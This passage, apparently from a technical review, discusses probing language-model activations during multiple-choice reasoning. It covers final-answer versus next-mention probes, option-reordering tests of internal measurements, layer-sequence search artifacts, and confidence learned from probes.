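The check also covers only signals that resemble the planted one. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), which uses planted signals for a different purpose, likewise states that they calibrate a test only for the class of signal injected. A model might encode its answer in another direction, or in a form that a simple probe can't read. Han and colleagues tried larger probes, with up to 6.3 million parameters, on activations from before the reasoning. Training accuracy rose from 30.0% to 95.9%, but accuracy on new questions never exceeded 19.3%, against a baseline of 17.6%. They did not try the larger probes at the tokens just before an option is mentioned.

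On questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Qwen3.5-4B showed the same ordering over a broad set of tokens. The narrower set, limited to tokens before the first mention of the final answer, had only 61 items, and Han and colleagues required 150. The planted signal also went undetected there at a dose of 0.1, so a low final-answer score on those questions is weaker evidence.

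### Models that go through the options in order

Lettered questions were a harder setting for the method. Han and colleagues first used the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The model gave a final letter within 4,096 tokens on 670 of 1,000 questions sampled from MMLU-Redux, but on only 15 of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, which were too few to analyse.

This is the model in which their probe barely beat its baseline a quarter of the way through the reasoning. Early answers were hard to detect in it. Boppana and colleagues' own probe averaged 64.5% on it, far less than on R1, and its accuracy rose only late in the reasoning.

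The comparison of targets seemed to repeat the DecisionDepth result. The probes were tested on 432 tokens, each just before the model first named a wrong option and before it had named its final one. They identified the next option 79.4% of the time and the final letter 30.3% of the time. The gap was 0.422. After the model had mentioned its final option, accuracy on the final letter rose to 40.8%.

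One control failed, however. Han and colleagues shuffled the next-option targets, which should have reduced that probe to the chance level of one third, but it scored 42.6%. Chance is presumably one third rather than one quarter because the final option can't be the next one at these tokens.

This happens because models tend to discuss options in order. If a model always started with A and worked down the list, the first wrong option it named would be A whenever its final answer was B, C or D. Every target in those cases would be A, so shuffling the targets would change nothing, and a probe could score 100% without using the activations. The real model was less regular, but still regular enough to make the baseline unreliable. With 42.6% as the baseline, the gap shrinks to 0.332. That is still large, but Han and colleagues do not count the result as a replication because they had fixed the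 rule in advance. A second attempt on the same model, with a probe that pooled over the whole text, failed a similar check and produced no statistics.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was worse suited to the method. It listed the options from A to D and then stated its conclusion without a letter, so the next letter it wrote depended on how far down the list it was, not on which option it was most likely to choose. Han and colleagues stopped before training any probes.

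### Qwen3-8B, where the final answer dominates

The third model gave valid results in the opposite direction. Han and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-8B's reasoning about MMLU-Redux questions and tested them on 467 other MMLU questions, including ones the model got wrong. They used attention probes like Boppana and colleagues', which pool over everything from the start of the prompt. $M_t$ was the first option letter in the next 64 tokens, and the test covered every reasoning token at which that letter differed from the final answer. The baseline for both targets was the most common letter.

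| Layer | Next mention above baseline | Final answer above baseline | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 | 23.0 points | 62.8 points | −0.398 |
| 31 | 17.3 points | 57.6 points | −0.403 |

Both targets were readable, but the final answer was much more readable than the option about to be mentioned. The interval for the difference at layer 22 runs from −0.459 to −0.336, and results were very similar across all three training seeds.

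Several further analyses, which Han and colleagues planned only after seeing the result, make it unlikely that the final-answer probe was detecting mentions:

- Before the reasoning had referred to any option letter, the probe already beat its baseline by 40.2 points.
- On the 102 questions that the model answered wrongly, the probe output the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5% of the time. It was not solving the questions itself.
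- Repeating the most recently mentioned letter would beat the baseline by only 17.5 points.

Mentions still made a difference. On 242 questions with test tokens both before and after the first mention of the final answer, accuracy rose from 73.1% before the mention to 90.0% after it.

The next-mention probe also worked, though less well. It was right 62.6% of the time when the next letter was not the question's most frequent one, so it followed changes in the text. It output the final letter, which was wrong by construction, at 35.2% of the tested tokens. On DecisionDepth, the coming word was likely to confuse an answer probe, but here the final answer interfered with predicting the coming word.

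The size of the difference is weak evidence of how much information the model holds about each target, because $F$ stays the same throughout a piece of reasoning while $M_t$ keeps changing. Always predicting the best single letter for each question would give 100% accuracy on the final answer but only 57.7% on the next mention.

These results make it unlikely that Boppana and colleagues' early readings simply reflected the option about to be mentioned. On the history question, for example, the probe stayed at B while R1 kept going through the options one by one, whereas a probe that detected the next mention would have changed with each option.

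### Why the order reversed

Han and colleagues changed the model, the task, the choice of tokens and the probe when they moved from DecisionDepth to MMLU. At least two of these changes favour the final answer over the option about to be mentioned. A probe that pools over the whole text can keep using the option list in the prompt, which helps when the target stays the same throughout. Also, the activations may not yet encode a letter that the model will write 60 tokens later, whereas on DecisionDepth the mention was always imminent.

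Han and colleagues tried to separate the factors by running two models on both tasks with the MMLU method, but the next-mention probes did not train reliably on DecisionDepth. For Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of the 12 probes reduced their training error. They attribute this to the probes or their training and warn that it isn't evidence that the activations lack the information. The same kind of information had been easy to read with the simpler probe.

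In the one part of the comparison that produced numbers, Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer on MMLU, with a difference of −0.356 at layer 19. This result is exploratory because Han and colleagues wrote new rules for it after some preliminary training checks failed. If it holds, the choice of model alone can't explain the reversal, since Qwen3.5-4B showed the opposite order on DecisionDepth.

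The task probably matters. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, also fitted one type of probe separately to upcoming words and to the final answer, across 12 tasks. On MMLU and on common-sense questions, Qwen3-32B's activations gave a rough signal of the answer near the start of the reasoning. On a task that asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 after the model had counted the second-last digit, and 0.94 after the last. Such a task has no early answer to find, so an answer probe has little to detect except the text the model is writing. Even on the easier tasks, the early signal was generally less accurate than the model's answers without reasoning, which is why Xu and colleagues call it a gist and not a plan.

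### Four slot codes before the reasoning

Han and colleagues also looked for the final answer on MMLU at a single point in the prompt, before any reasoning. Their probe scores each option by comparing the activation with a vector for that option. They first made these vectors from the option texts, which would have made this a content probe. But the four option texts in an MMLU question are often close in meaning, and the probe failed to recover even a planted answer. They discarded the attempt because a negative result would have been uninformative.

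They then replaced the texts with four fixed vectors, one for each slot, and used the same four in every question. With a planted slot code, the probe was right 100% of the time at full dose and 88.2% of the time at one tenth of that dose. They tested the natural activations only after this check. Accuracy there was 26.6%, compared with 25.0% for chance and 27.6% for always choosing the most common slot.

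This failure to detect the answer is well calibrated, but it doesn't prove that the answer was absent. The planted code was a fixed vector that the experimenters chose and added in the same way to every activation. A model's own code could be fainter or take a different form in different questions. The reported $z$ of 1.26 implies a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the threshold was three standard errors, as on DecisionDepth, the probe had to reach about 29% to count as a detection, and a weak natural signal could easily fall short of that.

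The test also covered only one token and one layer. A four-way probe at the wrong token or layer would have found little in Wong and colleagues' models too. The attention probe on Qwen3-8B avoided this problem because it could use every token of the prompt.

### Attempts to change the next mention and the answer

Han and colleagues ran two interventions on Qwen3.5-4B and DecisionDepth, but neither settles what these signals do. In the first, they pushed layer-20 activations in the direction that most increased the probe's score for another candidate. To check the method, they applied it at the point where the model gives its answer, where it should have had an obvious effect. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the intervention.

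In the second, they replaced the whole activation before one mention of a candidate with the activation before a mention of a different candidate in the same text. The model then mentioned that other candidate 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random token. When the replacement came from before another mention of the same candidate, the next mention stayed the same in 98.2% of cases. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, about the same as without any intervention (0.3%).

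So the next mention can change without changing the final answer. But the patch overwrote everything in the vector, including whatever the model uses to write the next word, and Han and colleagues say its success was nearly to be expected. The result doesn't identify a separate variable for the next mention, and they didn't set in advance how small an effect on the answer would count as none.

### A passing mention or a temporary choice

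A model may name an option because it is working down the list or because that option is its current answer. The target $M_t$ is the same in both cases. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases by forcing an answer after each sentence of the reasoning. It classes a confident answer as a final guess if it matches the answer the model finally gives, and as a mid-guess if it differs. If the model's confidence is below a threshold, the paper records no guess.

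They tested GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. In GPT-OSS, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma reached this point after 13 to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS after 43 to 68%. These averages exclude questions the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, so they don't cover the easy cases in which Boppana and colleagues found answers from the start.

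Scalena and colleagues then trained attention probes to predict which of the three stages the model was in. No stage corresponds to a slot or a letter, so the probes can't succeed merely by detecting either, and they don't identify which option the model favours.

Forced answers also allow a stricter test of whether a model has settled on a choice than a single confident reading does. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* counts a model as committed only once its forced answer is correct at the current point and at every later one. In the paper's arithmetic tasks, models usually committed near the end of their reasoning.

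### Using two targets with rearranged options

Dual-target probing separates the option a model will choose from the one it will mention, but it can't separate an option's slot from its label here, because both targets in Han and colleagues' lettered experiments are letters in the usual order. The 102 wrong answers don't separate them either, because if the model wrongly chose A out of a bias towards the first slot, a probe that detected the slot would predict the wrong answer just as well as one that detected the letter.

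Permutation alone also cannot replace the second target. If relabelling showed that a probe followed an option's letter halfway through the reasoning, that letter could belong to either the final answer or the option about to be mentioned. Cox and colleagues largely avoided this problem by taking activations before the reasoning began.

The two methods fit together well when there are four options. Train a four-way probe on standard prompts and freeze it, then run the model on a prompt that labels its four slots B, A, D, C. Take a token at which the model will finally choose the first option but is about to mention the third. Each possible output now has a different explanation:

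| Probe's output | What it matches |
| --- | --- |
| A | slot of the final answer (first) |
| B | label of the final answer |
| C | slot of the next mention (third) |
| D | label of the next mention |

The same prompts would show whether a model that goes through its options takes them in the order they are printed or in alphabetical order by label. It would discuss B first if it used the printed order, and A, which is in the second slot, if it used alphabetical order. The baseline for predicting the next mention would have to account for whichever order the model uses.

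Relabelling is harder here than when the model answers immediately, because the model writes new reasoning for each version of the prompt. The versions therefore have no matching tokens to compare, and the model's final choice may change too. The experimenter would have to record both targets again for each run and collect enough tokens of the kind in the table from each.

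## Internal measurements repeated under a new option order

Reordering the options can also test internal measurements other than a probe's choice of letter. In 2026, three groups used it to study how far an activation moves between versions of a question, whether changing a model's sequence of layers really fixes an answer, and how a confidence score learned from a probe behaves. All three moved the option texts and kept the letters in their usual order, so their tests can separate the effect of content from that of slot and label, but can't separate slot from label.

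### Matching logits by content

In *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that take both images and text. They wrote 19,452 four-option questions about photographs of plants, animals and landmarks. Each question has a reference version and five variants: a paraphrase, a translation, a closer photograph, a more distant one and a new option order.

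To compare answers across orders, they match the logits by content before checking for a flip. In the white-object prompt, for example, white is A and black is C, and moving every text two places makes white C. If the logit of A is 20 in the original order, the logit of C is 20 in the shuffled order, and all the others are 14, then a comparison by letter shows A losing 6 points and C gaining 6. But white has a logit of 20 in both orders, so the answer is the same when the logits are matched by content.

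### The decision subspace

Shi and colleagues also compare the activations at the last token of the prompt, at layers 50%, 65% and 80% of the way through the model. The *drift* $\Delta h$ is the activation in the variant minus the activation in the reference version. Much of it may have no effect on the answer. To find the part that could, they compute a matrix $J$, the Jacobian, on the reference prompt. It has one row per option, which gives the effect of a small change in each number of the activation on that option's logit. The predicted change in the four logits is then

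$$\delta = J\,\Delta h$$

The four rows span a subspace of at most four dimensions, called the *decision subspace*. Drift orthogonal to this subspace does not change the predicted logits.

In four of the models, Shi and colleagues measured how much of the drift's squared length lay in this subspace. The share was 2.2% for paraphrases and changes of view, and 10.1% for a new option order. Both are far above the 0.1% or so that four dimensions would hold if the drift were in a random direction, given that these models' activations are 4,096 or 5,120 numbers wide. Because the shares are proportions, they don't show whether a new order also caused more drift in total.

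Drift in the subspace also helped predict which answers flipped across the variants. Adding it to a baseline that included the model's original margin raised the AUROC from 0.835 to 0.884, while adding drift in a random four-dimensional subspace raised it to 0.861.

### How the answer can stay the same while the activation shifts

A large share of drift can fall in the decision subspace even when the model is no less sure of its answer. Shi and colleagues match the final logits by content, but they reuse $J$ from the reference prompt. Black is option C in that prompt, so the direction that raises black's logit is the direction that raises C. When white moves to C, a model that picks white again must raise C, which is measured as support for black under the fixed $J$.

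A slot signal has the same effect, because moving the activation towards "third" in the reference prompt also leads to C. A signal for only the content "white" would not need to move, since later layers could find white's new position and letter. The drift is therefore evidence that these activations contain more than content, but the extra information could be the slot or the label.

The study's *margin retention score* has the same ambiguity. For each rival option, it takes the predicted loss of the chosen option's lead as a fraction of the original lead, and keeps the largest loss. If $\bar D$ is the average of this loss over the three layers, the score is

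$$\mathrm{MRS} = \frac{1}{1+\bar D}$$

A score of 1 means the model lost none of its lead. In the example, white led black by 6. If all three layers already held the new slot or letter, the fixed matrix could predict a fall of 6 for white and a rise of 6 for black. This predicted loss of 12 is twice the original lead, so the score would be 1/3 even though the model answered correctly and just as decisively.

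LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, scored 0.832 under paraphrase and 0.412 when the options were reordered. Much of the drop may come from the answer moving to a different slot and letter, because accuracy changed little between the conditions.

Shi and colleagues argue that their measure doesn't penalise models for this move. They point out that the remaining layers still have to bind the answer to a symbol, as in the two-step account by Wong and colleagues, and conclude that the directions at their chosen layers mostly reflect content. They add that strong models score well, with InternVL3.5-38B at 0.971 under a new order. They also cite 0.970 for Qwen3.5-9B, but that is its score for changed views, and its score under a new order is 0.898.

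A model can score high without a content code. If the choice hasn't reached the last token by the layers measured, that token's activation can't change with the choice. In Olmo, the choice reached the last token three quarters of the way through the network, later than two of the three depths used here. More accurate models also don't always score higher. Qwen3.5-4B answered 83.8% of questions correctly and scored 0.721 under a new order, while the 0.8B version answered 68.1% correctly and scored 0.789.

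Repeating the analysis with the options relabelled in place, and again with the options moved along with their labels, would show whether the drift depends on an option's position or its label.

### Layer sequences that fix an answer

An intervention can also depend on the option order. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) improves a model's answers without changing its weights, by skipping some blocks of layers and running others more than once. A search tries many of these layer sequences on a question to find ones that give the right answer. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues rebuilt this search in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026). One of their tests used Qwen3-8B and the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options.

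The search makes 200 attempts per question. Each attempt runs one sequence and gets a reward of 1 if the right letter has the highest logit among the option letters, and 0 otherwise. The unmodified model was right on 42.2% of the questions. For 99.2% of them, the search found an altered sequence that gave the right letter.

Westerhoff and colleagues then shuffled the options at random and ran the successful sequences again, without a new search:

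| Questions | Layers | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| unmodified model wrong at first | unmodified | 0% | 21.3% |
| unmodified model wrong at first | found by search | 94.2% | 17.7% |
| unmodified model right at first | unmodified | 100% | 70.1% |
| unmodified model right at first | found by search | 96.8% | 36.6% |

The unmodified model starts at 0% and 100% because its own answers define the two groups. The searched sequences start slightly below 100% because small rounding differences between runs changed a few answers.

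The unmodified model's accuracy over all questions fell only slightly after the options were shuffled, from 42.2% to 41.9%. Its individual answers changed much more, but about as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The 21.3% in the first row is therefore the fairest comparison for the searched sequences. On questions that the search had apparently fixed, the altered model did slightly worse after a shuffle than the unmodified model.

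### The selection effect

The search can produce this pattern by chance. Suppose every altered sequence gave a random letter. With ten options, each attempt would be right one time in ten, so 22 independent attempts would have a 90% chance of including a right answer, and 200 would be practically certain to include one. The search would keep a sequence that had given the right letter by luck. After a shuffle, that sequence would be right about 10% of the time.

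Real attempts are not independent, because many sequences share the same edits. But the measured 17.7% is close enough to 10% to suggest that most sequences did not make the model better at finding the correct text.

Another of the study's experiments shows what some of them did instead. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a small network to propose useful sequences for each question. On 2,800 test questions it always proposed the same five, which were the unmodified model and four versions with one block of layers skipped:

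| Layers skipped | Most frequent answer | Accuracy | Same letter after shuffle | Same text after shuffle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | A (30.5%) | 43.9% | 25.3% | 48.9% |
| 20–23 | C (75.9%) | 13.1% | 76.5% | 13.1% |
| 24–27 | F (59.4%) | 17.5% | 63.3% | 15.1% |
| 28–31 | A (73.5%) | 27.2% | 62.5% | 21.1% |
| 32–35 | A (30.6%) | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.5% |

Skipping layers 20–23 makes the model answer C on about three quarters of the questions, regardless of content. When C is the right answer, the search would reward this edit. Skipping the last four layers has little effect on accuracy, which helps explain why altered sequences lost less accuracy on questions the model could already answer.

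At least one of the five sequences gave the right letter on 62.5% of the test questions. Westerhoff and colleagues matched this without altering any layers by combining the unmodified model's answer with the four fixed answers A, B, C and D. At least one of these five answers was right on 62.8% of the questions.

The shuffle shows that these edits don't make the model follow the correct answer's content, but it can't show whether skipping layers 20–23 favours the letter C or the third position.

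A search could instead reward a sequence only if it is right in two orders that put the correct text under different letters. An edit that always produces C would then fail. But a sequence that gave unrelated letters in the two orders would still pass one time in a hundred, and 200 independent attempts would produce at least one pass 87% of the time. The experimenter would therefore also need to test the winner on an order the search had not used. The same precaution applies when choosing the best of many attention heads or steering directions by whether they produce one particular letter.

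### Confidence learned from a probe

A probe can predict whether a model's answer is correct without identifying the option. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe on the activation after a model's written reasoning, at the last token before its answer. They then used the probe to teach a model to state better confidence scores.

They sampled responses in which Qwen3-14B gave an answer and a confidence, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited text. The resulting model states its confidence without a probe. For comparison, they trained another model in the same way, but replaced each stated confidence with the share of correct answers among 20 sampled for that question.

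For multiple choice, Xi and colleagues used 40 MMLU subjects, with 10,235 questions for training and 1,502 for testing. They put the options in a new random order for each training response. For testing, they asked each question with the options in four rotations and sampled five responses per rotation.

To measure how much confidence changed with the order, they averaged the five stated scores in each order $j$ to get $m_{q,j}$ for question $q$. These averages would differ a little by chance even if the order had no effect. If $w_q$ is the variance among responses to the same prompt, the expected chance variance of an average is $w_q/5$, so they subtract it:

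$$\sigma_{\text{order}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{Q}\sum_q \max\left(\mathrm{Var}_j(m_{q,j}) - \frac{w_q}{5},\, 0\right)}$$

Here $Q$ is the number of questions. The results also include the *expected calibration error*, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group:

| Source of confidence | Calibration error | Spread across orders | Spread across repeats |
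| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| original model's statement | 0.085 | 0.018 | 0.042 |
| probe on the original model | 0.030 | 0.051 | 0.084 |
| model trained on sampled accuracy | 0.109 | 0.072 | 0.198 |
| model trained on probe scores | 0.023 | 0.036 | 0.088 |

The original model has the smallest spread across orders, but only because its stated confidence is near 0.9 for almost every answer. The two trained models were about equally accurate, but the one that learned from the probe had half the spread and about a fifth of the calibration error of the other. On 1,000 ten-option MMLU-Pro questions, which neither model had trained on, the probe-trained model again had about half the spread (0.043 against 0.085).

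### Questions whose answer changes with the order

Xi and colleagues then took the most common answer in each rotation and grouped the questions by whether it stayed the same. These are the average confidences:

| Source of confidence | Same right answer in all four orders | Answer changes with the order | Same wrong answer in all four orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| original model's statement | 0.938 | 0.848 | 0.889 |
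| probe on the original model | 0.909 | 0.573 | 0.674 |
| model trained on sampled accuracy | 0.922 | 0.514 | 0.652 |
| model trained on probe scores | 0.908 | 0.622 | 0.694 |

When the answer changed with the option order, accuracy was between 42% and 45%. The original model's stated confidence was still almost 85%. For the model trained on probe scores, it was 62%, which is much better but still 17 points above that model's accuracy.

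The model trained on sampled accuracy came closer on average, stating 51% confidence against an accuracy of 44%, but its individual statements varied widely. The *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalises this scatter. On questions with a pooled accuracy between 35% and 65%, this model scored 0.387 and the one trained on probe scores scored 0.276. Always stating 50% would have scored better, at 0.25, so neither model separated its right answers from its wrong ones well on these questions.

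The last column of the table shows a more serious weakness. When the model gave the same wrong answer in every order, it was right in only about 4% of its responses, yet the probe's average score was 0.674, higher than for answers that changed with the order, which were right ten times as often. The probe seems to partly detect how settled the model's choice is, and a settled choice can be wrong. The model trained on the probe's scores has the same weakness.

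A correctness score has no classes for slots or letters, so it doesn't need to change when the right text moves from A to C. If the model picks the same text in every order, any effect of the order on its confidence must come from something else, such as the text's slot, its label or the arrangement of the other options. But $\sigma_{\text{order}}$ also includes questions where the chosen text changes, and the confidence should often change with it. For example, if a model is right in two orders and wrong in the other two, a perfect score would be 1, 1, 0 and 0. Computing the spread only for questions where the model picks the same text in every order would remove such cases. Averaging the confidence separately for answers in each slot would then show whether the model is more confident about, say, first options.
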